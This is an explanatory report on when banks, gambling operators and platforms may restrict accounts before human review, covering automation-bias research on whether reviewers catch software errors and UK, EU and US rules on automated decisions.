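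The length of the review matters if h changes over time. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is misusing an account, and m is £50. On Friday night h is £5, so the bank should freeze the account. On Monday the rent is due and h rises to £100. If nobody has reviewed the case by then, the bank should lift or narrow the freeze, even though it has learned nothing new about the customer. A narrower restriction, such as the holds on single deposits that the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to use where possible, keeps h low, so it can reasonably last longer.

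### Customers who gamble elsewhere

A block prevents harm only if the customer stops gambling. In the £50 example, if blocked customers lose 60% as much on another site, the block prevents only £20 of harm an hour. If h is £5, the threshold then rises from 9% to 20%.

It is hard to know how many customers get around a restriction by opening a new account. The Gambling Commission's *AG Communications Limited Public Statement* (2025) describes a customer who had excluded themselves from gambling with the company, then registered more than 100 new accounts by varying their name, email address and postal address. Over 21 months the customer lost about £19,000. At Maple, a customer got around the automated checks by swapping a first name and surname, and the company did not find the account until the next day. Both customers returned to an operator that already had their details, although it would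 presumably have been easier to join a competitor with no record of them.

A competitor also lacks the customer's history, which may include months of overnight play and several failed phone calls. After closing the account, the original operator can no longer call the customer, enforce a deposit limit or notice that things are getting worse. A tight limit or a long break may therefore protect some customers better than closure, though others may need to lose access completely. Gambling Commission guidance suggests ending the relationship particularly when a customer has a brain injury or takes medication that increases risk-taking.

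Sharing warnings between operators could make a closure more effective. Some operators have tried this through a scheme called GamProtect, according to the Gambling Commission. But a mistaken warning could shut a customer out of many sites at once. So while an operator can reasonably block an account on its own site in seconds, it should have a person check the case before it warns others.

### Suspected scam payments

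A scam victim can lose everything in a single transfer. If the bank sends the money first and reviews the payment afterwards, the reviewer may have nothing left to protect. The harm is better treated as a single loss, L, than as an amount per hour. The bank should hold the payment when

pL > (1 − p)hT.

The length of the review no longer cancels out. If L is £5,000 and each hour's delay costs an honest customer £20, a two-hour hold is worthwhile when p is above 0.8%, and a three-day hold only when p is above about 22%. A 6% chance of fraud, roughly the rate among held payments in the simulation of Brazil's Pix system, would therefore justify a two-hour hold but not a three-day one.

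Holds on Pix last an hour at most, which suits a system that often flags honest customers. Singapore's restriction orders are much broader and can last for months, so it makes sense that a police officer has to assess the facts first. A bank could still need to hold the payment briefly while the officer decides, because the victim might otherwise send the money before the order arrives.

A hold also has to give someone a chance to change the outcome. If the victim still believes the scammer when the bank lifts the hold, the hold has only delayed the loss. If half of all victims change their minds during a hold, its expected benefit is halved, and the threshold for the three-day hold rises from 22% to about 37%. Calling the customer in the first hour may do more good than extending the hold by two days.

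An hour's delay could cost some customers far more than £20, so the bank should ask about deadlines when it places the hold.

### Limits based on age

QuinnBet set lower deposit limits for customers aged 18 to 24, whom the Gambling Commission considers more vulnerable to gambling harm. Staff applied the limits by hand, which could take several hours. According to the Commission, one young adult deposited eight times the intended monthly limit before staff applied it, and lost all the money within a day.

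A person reviewing that account would have had little to judge, because the operator knew the customer's age and had already decided that everyone in the age group should have a lower limit. Software could have applied the limit when the account opened, leaving staff to handle wrong birth dates and requests for exceptions.

It is less clear whether age alone should decide the limit. In its consultation response, the Gambling Commission wrote that operators should tailor restrictions to the individual and not base them solely on demographic factors. Yet when it criticised QuinnBet for applying its age limits late, it did not object to the limits themselves. A modest limit for new young customers that staff could later raise might satisfy both concerns, but closing an account because its owner is 20 would not.

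Social media platforms often don't know a user's age. Under Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, a platform may have to act on an estimate, and an adult who looks young or posts about school could lose an account by mistake. One more day online usually does a 15-year-old much less harm than a night of heavy gambling can do to an adult. If m is £1 an hour and h is £5, the platform should wait for proof of age unless p is above 83%. If a stranger is sending the child threats, m is much higher and the platform has good reason to restrict contact at once. The law may also require faster action than this calculation would justify.

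When a platform acts before a person has reviewed the case, it can suspend the account without deleting anything, so a 17-year-old who proves their age a week later gets back their photographs and contacts.

### Blocks that nobody reviews

The best argument for restricting an account before a person reviews it is that this gives people time to think. Once a block has stopped the losses, the firm has little reason to let software make the final decision. An employee can wait until the customer is awake and sober, hear their explanation and choose something less drastic than closure.

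The same block also gives the operator much less reason to hurry. The operator risks a penalty for every hour it does nothing while an account stays open, but once the account is blocked, delay mostly harms the customer. The Commission's guidance sets no deadline for staff to review an immediate block.

Review backlogs can be long. Football Pools staff were supposed to contact customers who reached a financial threshold, but the Gambling Commission found that in some cases the company did not create a risk profile until two months later, leaving those customers without protection in the meantime. If the company had blocked customers first and reviewed them at the same speed, those who were gambling safely could have been locked out for two months.

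Firms can set a deadline for the review and decide in advance what happens if nobody meets it. On Pix, the payment then goes through, which spares honest customers a long delay but lets some fraudulent payments through. If a block continues until someone reviews it, honest customers wait longer when there are too few reviewers. A gambling operator could avoid both extremes by replacing an expired block with a low deposit limit. A bank could release wages and enough money for bills while still holding the suspicious payment.

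Customer appeals are a weak safeguard against mistaken blocks. There seem to be no published figures on how often gamblers appeal, but TikTok users rarely appeal automated actions. A gambler without a problem may open an account elsewhere instead, and one who is struggling may be too ashamed to appeal or relieved to be blocked. Someone desperate to win back losses, however, has a strong reason to object. Reviewers may therefore hear from some of the customers who most need the block but never see many of the mistaken blocks.

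Customers are also unlikely to complain that a restriction is too weak. One Betfair customer lost £12,300 in five weeks before the company tried to make contact. When it couldn't reach the customer, it set a monthly deposit limit of £500 and let the customer keep gambling. The Gambling Commission thought Betfair should have considered stopping deposits until it had spoken to the customer. A review that started only if the customer objected would probably never have found the problem.

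Reviewing every block would cost more, as operators told the Commission, but they don't have to keep every block in place until someone reviews it. A customer with one unusual night could get a 24-hour break that ends automatically, followed by a deposit limit and closer monitoring. Staff would then have more time for customers the operator wants to keep out for longer, and could speak to them before making the block permanent.

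## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but in experiments they have also followed bad advice, missed problems the machine missed, and made good recommendations worse. They seem to do best when they have information the machine lacked and the authority to act on it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an automated alert that is wrong, such as leaving Helen Marsh's account frozen because the software flagged it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the software gave no alert. For example, a reviewer who checks only the payment the software highlights may miss signs elsewhere in the file that someone is controlling the customer.

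### The flight simulator experiment

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. The student had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on the map.

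Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges or map contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

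Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while causing mistakes that people would seldom make alone. At a bank, the new mistakes may harm different customers from those the aid helps.

The students expected the aid to make mistakes. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. Telling reviewers that software makes mistakes may therefore do little to stop them from following it.

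Professional pilots can also act on a machine's mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough evidence.

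Skitka suggested that people miss a computer's mistakes because they take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task with it, and treat it as an authority. Alberdi (2009) warns that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misrepresent their causes. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, a bank reviewer might uphold a wrong flag because nothing in the file contradicts it, and training would not supply the missing evidence.

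### When reviewers have no extra information

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people improve recommendations they can change. They asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status, and received a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations. Some participants had to accept them, while others could change them.

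The group that had to accept the recommendations was off by an average of 17.4 percentile points. The group that could change them was off by 18.0, so human involvement made the predictions slightly worse. Participants in the second group changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. But they changed only 60% of the least accurate quarter, compared with 64% of the rest, and when they did change those, they made smaller changes.

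The participants had the same facts as the model, so they probably had no way to tell which recommendations were badly wrong. A pupil who did far better than expected could have the same profile as one who did not. Helen Marsh's first reviewer had a similar problem.

The people who could change the recommendations also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 in the other group. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the review has improved the decision. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with different information, might do better.

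Experts can also give up a correct judgement when a machine gives a different answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the specialists assessed the same images with an AI system, whose estimates were very accurate for about half the images and often wrong for the others.

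The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in DNA testing. In 560 assessments with AI help, the specialists switched from their original answer to the AI system's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

However, the AI system brought the specialists' estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Both results are possible because a small shift near the threshold can reverse a yes-or-no answer, while a larger improvement elsewhere may not change it. A freeze is also a yes-or-no decision, so a bank needs to know how many decisions its software changes for the better and how many for the worse.

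The 7% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right or the specialist had already made a mistake. The rate must have been higher among correct answers that the system contradicted. However, the specialists might have changed some answers on a second look anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

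The specialists had only ten seconds for half of the images. They replaced correct answers with wrong ones equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280 assessments in each condition. But when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. They also gave more weight to the AI system's advice under the limit. More experienced specialists relied on it less.

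### Experts who go their own way

In real workplaces, experts sometimes pay little attention to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run during the 2022 admissions season at a selective US university. Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 predicting the applicant's chance of admission. Two models with similar overall accuracy gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

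For applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the likelihood of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect either. The officers could read recommendation letters that the models did not use, and the university did not admit or reject anyone based on the score alone.

The experiment does not rule out some influence. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, and the results are compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would increase admissions by roughly a quarter. The experiment also measured whether scores swayed the officers, not whether the officers made good decisions. An officer who ignored every score to avoid bad advice would also miss the good advice.

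Judges also often depart from algorithms. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges who receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, and find no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges who saw a risk assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see one.

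Frequent overrides are not necessarily correct. One study in the review found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended and others made worse ones, although both groups had information that the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The others were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

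Overrides can also be unfair. Lee and colleagues cite a Kentucky study in which judges were more likely to override a recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Whether judges should follow an algorithm also depends on how good it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which a machine learning model could have reduced crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But in the court trial, the risk assessment's recommendations would have been unnecessarily harsh and wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, so deferring to them would have made decisions worse.

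### What the child-welfare screeners knew

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, but the fault sometimes made the software use incorrect data, such as a zero where a family had a history with child services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

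When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. Once these families had been investigated, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners had often recognised a real risk.

The screeners knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account. They could also look up the correct data, which was still in the family's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

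The software displayed no explanation of its scores and no list of the data it had used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such a list might have helped screeners find the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. An explanation beside a bank's fraud flag could have either effect.

The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest-risk cases carried a label that made investigation the default, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 66% of all cases with the label and 57% of those that should not have had it, which shows that they recognised some of the mistakes. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation anyway. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that screeners noticed when a score was too high.

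This result is less encouraging for customers with restricted accounts, because a wrongly flagged customer has a risk score that is too high. A reviewer who is good at recognising danger that the software missed may still be reluctant to dismiss a warning.

Whether reviewers catch a mistake also depends on what kind it is. Like the screeners, a bank reviewer can correct a wrong entry, such as the label on Atilio Andrade's business, but cannot find a receipt that was never in the file.

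### Can a reviewer make a flawed system acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Such policies often let an agency use an algorithm provided a person can step in. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

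If that is right, the condition gives little protection but makes the algorithm seem safe. An agency can then adopt a flawed system and, when it causes harm, blame the employee who was supposed to correct it. Green proposes that agencies first justify in writing their use of any algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could proceed. An agency should not use an untrustworthy algorithm even if a person checks its decisions.

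A similar objection applies to the American Bankers Association's assurance about human review, because the association gave no figures with it on how often reviewers reject a flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take a more favourable view of human oversight, because the screeners prevented some of the harm that the faulty scores could have caused. Software faults are always possible, and a fully automated system would have acted on the faulty scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise think the research on judges should reduce fears of automation bias. But their evidence addresses only part of Green's argument, because judges who disregard a score do not necessarily correct its mistakes.

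Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, so the disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Supporters of human review can point to cases where it helped, but Green wants each agency to show that it will help before relying on it.

Another reply is that even poor reviewers may be better than none. At the bank with 5,895 flagged accounts, about 15% of those accounts involve misuse. If its reviewers wrongly upheld 57% of the flags on honest customers (the screeners' figure for wrongly labelled cases) and missed 20% of misuse, the expected cost per flagged account would be about £234, using the same costs as in the freeze example. If the software froze every account without review, it would be £339.

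But leaving all the flagged accounts open would cost only £153 per account. The reviewers would therefore be improving a policy that the bank should not have adopted, which is close to Green's concern. Review would be better than leaving the accounts open only if the reviewers wrongly froze fewer than about a third of the honest customers.

Green's solution is for public bodies. Voters do not approve a private bank's fraud model, and publishing its details could help criminals avoid detection. A regulator could instead ask the bank to show, in confidence, that its reviewers find mistakes.

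### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

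One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted. Early news reports emphasised human error, but Elish points out that the control room was badly designed and that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

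Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to blaming them without considering the people who designed and managed the plant. Similarly, the reviewer who left Helen Marsh's account frozen shares some responsibility for the mistake. But other people at the bank had set the threshold for a freeze and decided what information the reviewer would see.

In the account cases described so far, regulators punished companies and did not single out reviewers. Companies may still blame reviewers internally, as Mariola Marzouk's description of cautious investigators suggests.

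De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that accountability reduces automation bias. But if a bank holds reviewers responsible only for fraud they miss, they have good reason to think hard before clearing an account but little reason to do so before upholding a freeze.

### From hospitals and courts to bank accounts

None of these experiments tested people who review restricted accounts, and some features of that work, such as how often the machine is right, could make the results very different. Skitka's computer aid was right 94% of the time, but only 15% of the flags are correct in the example of the bank with 5,895 flags.

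Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss every alert, a problem known as alert fatigue. They would then clear more honest customers but also miss more misuse. This can happen only if reviewers find out that the alerts were false, and banks often never learn whether an account was misused. If reviewers hear about the fraud they missed but not about the honest customers they restricted, they may trust the software more than they should.

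The volume of work also differs. The pathologists assessed 20 images in each round, and Skitka's students dealt with 100 events in total. At ten minutes per case, a bank reviewer would handle about 210 cases in a 35-hour week. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) covers 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms. Only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm, and 149 of the 274 were in medicine.

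Reviewers could rely on software either more or less as they gain experience. Judges in Virginia paid less attention to risk scores over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But a bank employee who has always worked with a fraud score may never learn to investigate an account without one. The child-welfare screeners could already judge cases without a score when they received one, so their successors might not do as well.

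Time pressure probably affects account reviewers differently than it affected the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a ten-second countdown. A bank reviewer may have enough time to read a statement but not to wait for a customer to send a receipt, and so could uphold a wrongful freeze despite being careful.

The penalties for mistakes also differ. A wrong tumour estimate can harm a patient whether it is too high or too low. Judges are more like bank reviewers, because people can find out when a released defendant commits a crime but cannot know whether a jailed one would have. Judges still override algorithms often, so this imbalance does not always make people defer to algorithms. But judges have clear authority to decide and can hear arguments for the defendant, while a bank reviewer may have neither.

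The child-welfare agency had a practical reason to reject false alarms, since each investigation took staff time and it could not investigate every family. A bank can keep many accounts frozen with much less effort. Clearing a customer may take more work than leaving the restriction in place, because the reviewer has to find evidence and justify the decision, so bank reviewers may well catch fewer false alarms than the agency's screeners did, even with equally good information.

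*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which people's decisions depended on whether they saw an AI system's assessment before or after making their own judgement. Account reviewers often see the software's assessment first, because they receive cases it has flagged. Even if the bank hid Helen Marsh's score, a reviewer who opened her file from a queue of suspected fraud would already know the software had found something suspicious.

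## Does the law require a person to decide?

The answer depends on the country and on what the account is for. In the EU, a person has to make the decision to suspend a courier's account on a delivery app. In the UK, a bank can usually let software freeze a customer's account, provided the customer can have a person review the freeze afterwards. Bank customers in the US have no general right to have a person make or review the decision.

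### The UK's new rules

Until 5 February 2026, UK law let firms make significant decisions about people entirely by software in only a few situations. On that date, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply to decisions made before they took effect.

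Article 22A defines which decisions the rules cover. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, a firm has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Fraud scoring is one kind of profiling.

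Article 22C allows firms to make such decisions if they provide four safeguards. The firm must tell the customer about the decision, and the customer must be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under Article 22D, the government can add safeguards or define meaningful involvement more precisely, if Parliament approves.

Article 22B limits this freedom in two ways that could affect restricted accounts. One limit covers sensitive information, such as health data. If a gambling operator's software infers that a customer has a gambling disorder, that inference may well count as health data. The operator could then let software decide alone only if the customer explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest.

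The other limit concerns the firm's legal basis for using the data. UK law now lists "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which a firm can use personal data without weighing the effect on the people concerned. They include preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, two of the main reasons for restricting accounts. But a firm that relies on a recognised legitimate interest cannot leave a significant decision to software. It must involve a person or find another legal basis, which may require it to weigh the customer's interests.

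### The frozen account in the regulator's guidance

In its draft guidance on the new articles, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank account frozen automatically over potential fraud. It says the freeze "can be" a significant decision because it affects the customer's finances and may cause further problems elsewhere.

A freeze that seriously affects one customer could be trivial for another who has three other accounts. The ICO expects a firm to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently identify who will be seriously affected. Banks seldom know who has money elsewhere, so they would probably have to treat every automated freeze as significant.

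It is less clear whether a simple rule makes a decision at all. In the ICO's view, a system that accepts some types of payment card and rejects others is only applying a choice that a person made earlier. QuinnBet's lower deposit limit for young gamblers fits that description fairly well. Bank of America's fraud filter is harder to classify because staff chose its three indicators in advance, but the bank used them to judge whether customers' claims were genuine. That seems closer to another of the ICO's examples, a lettings platform whose software uses people's history to assess how risky they are as tenants. If a firm could avoid the safeguards by replacing a score with a crude rule, some of the customers most likely to be harmed by mistakes would have the fewest rights.

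For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

These conditions apply to each decision separately. If a bank has a person check one freeze in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated.

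The review must also come before the firm applies the decision. Helen Marsh's bank froze her account before a reviewer read her file that evening, so under the draft guidance the freeze was solely automated, however careful the review was.

The ICO calls a person's part in making a decision "human involvement" and a review that the customer requests afterwards "human intervention". The check on Friday evening came too late to be involvement, and it was not intervention because Helen Marsh had not asked for it. The bank could argue that the reviewer made a second decision, to keep the freeze in place, but the first decision would still be solely automated. A quick check after every freeze therefore does little to help the bank meet its legal obligations, although it may correct mistakes sooner than any other kind of review.

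Tuesday's review, after she had sent the receipt, was closer to human intervention. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a firm should give the reviewer all the relevant data the system used and require them to consider any new evidence from the customer. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the decision. The firm has to act without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. Those limits suit a refused loan better than a frozen account, because someone whose rent is due on Monday could lose a great deal within a month.

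The right to information can also conflict with the ban on tipping off. The Act lets the police withhold the safeguards to avoid obstructing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if no one requests it. Article 22C contains no equivalent for banks. A similar duty would help customers who cannot contest a freeze effectively because the bank cannot tell them the reason for it.

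The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D are already law, but the detailed tests could still change.

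### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU has kept the original Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European regulators read this right as a ban that applies even if nobody objects.

The ban has three exceptions. Software can decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An EU bank that qualifies for one of these two exceptions is therefore in much the same position as a UK bank.

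Banks have a reasonable argument for an exception when they freeze accounts over suspected fraud. The GDPR's introductory text gives fraud monitoring as an example of what the law may authorise software to do. A bank still needs a law that authorises this, or another exception, and whether it has one may depend on the country and the type of freeze.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the ban in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract.

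If SCHUFA's score had not counted as a decision, each company could have passed responsibility to the other. The bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had not refused the loan. An employee at the bank might have signed the refusal, but that made little difference if a low score nearly always led to one.

The judgment could also apply to account closures, since closing an account ends a contract. If an outside company sells fraud scores and a bank closes almost every account with a high one, the scoring company may legally be the one making the decisions. It is less clear how heavily a bank must rely on a score for this to apply. A bank that uses the score only to choose which customers to question probably does not rely on it enough. British courts can consider the judgment, but it does not bind them because it came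 after the UK left the EU.

From July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will add a more specific rule for banks and many gambling operators. They will be able to use automated processes to check customers, but a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship will require meaningful human intervention. The rule may not cover temporary freezes, which can do more harm than some closures.

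In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the proposal would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. A firm could also let software decide alone even where a person could have made the decision. Customers can now argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if the firm could have used staff, but the amendment would make that argument much weaker.

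National governments seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents them, appeared to drop the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

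### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act allows an online platform to use software for the first decision to remove a post or to suspend or close an account. The user then has at least six months to complain. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means.

"Supervision" could mean that an employee reads and decides each complaint, or that an employee oversees a system that drafts thousands of answers. The second arrangement would be hard to defend if the employee read almost none of the answers, but the article doesn't set a minimum amount of attention.

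The right also applies only if the user complains, and few TikTok users do. The article does not cover most customers of banks and gambling sites, because those firms are not online platforms under the Act. Small platforms are generally exempt as well.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies alongside the Digital Services Act. Closing an account through which a user earns a living could be a significant decision that needs a person from the start, but closing one used to watch videos probably would not be.

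### Why workers have stronger rights

Couriers, drivers and other people who work through apps have the clearest right to a human decision. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers self-employed workers as well as employees, and has no exception for cases where the worker consents to an automated decision or the contract makes one necessary.

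Under the directive, a platform must also give the people who oversee its software the authority to override automated decisions, and cannot dismiss or punish them for doing so. The GDPR gives bank investigators no comparable protection, although fear of blame may lead some of them to leave restrictions in place.

On 4 April 2023, before the directive, Amsterdam's court of appeal issued two rulings in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the court of appeal found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic. The court of appeal also ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions.

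The drivers won these cases under the GDPR, which also protects customers. Losing the account meant losing income, which helped the drivers because it made the decision plainly significant. A bank customer who cannot access a month's wages could make much the same argument.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. These included temporary suspensions over suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. A bank therefore can't assume that a freeze falls outside Article 22 just because it is temporary.

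Uber disputes the findings. The company said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the temporary suspensions for fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

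Treating workers and customers differently is hard to justify by the harm alone. A worker locked out of a delivery app loses future earnings, but a bank customer locked out of an account may lose access to all their money. The need for speed is a better reason, because a bank may have only seconds to stop payments when a hijacker is emptying an account. Requiring a person to act first would also prevent a gambling operator from blocking a customer at 3 a.m. unless it had staff on duty, which is roughly the opposite of what Britain's gambling code requires.

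But platforms face emergencies too. If a passenger reports an assault at night, the company needs someone available to suspend the driver. The EU has accepted that burden in its rule for workers. Banks would find it much easier to follow the same rule for closures, which can usually wait until morning.

### The United States

US federal law does not give bank customers a general right to a human decision. The 2022 order against Bank of America bans freezes based on a fraud filter alone, but it applies only to that bank.

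President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025 on fair banking responded to concern that banks were turning customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. It calls for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". The order does not require a person to carry out these analyses, and software can also analyse an individual's risk.

Regulators acted on the order's main concern. In October 2025 the OCC and another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to stop their examiners from criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. In December the OCC published early findings on the nine largest national banks, which it accused of having policies that restricted services to lawful industries such as firearms and oil. People had written those policies, and human review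 of each case would not have helped a gun shop if the reviewer had to apply a policy against gun shops.

Customers have somewhat more protection when a bank relies on a report from an outside company that tracks problem accounts. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bank must tell the customer that it used the report, and the customer can dispute any mistakes with the company that supplied it. The company must investigate, but the bank does not have to reconsider its decision.

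California's rules on automated decisions are closer to European law. They apply to businesses from 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are similar to the ICO's.

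The rules under California's privacy law cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, including current accounts. They do not list closures or freezes, though closing an account could reasonably count as denying one. But the law exempts personal data already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Most of the data a bank holds about its personal customers is exempt, so the rules will probably apply to few closures of ordinary bank accounts.

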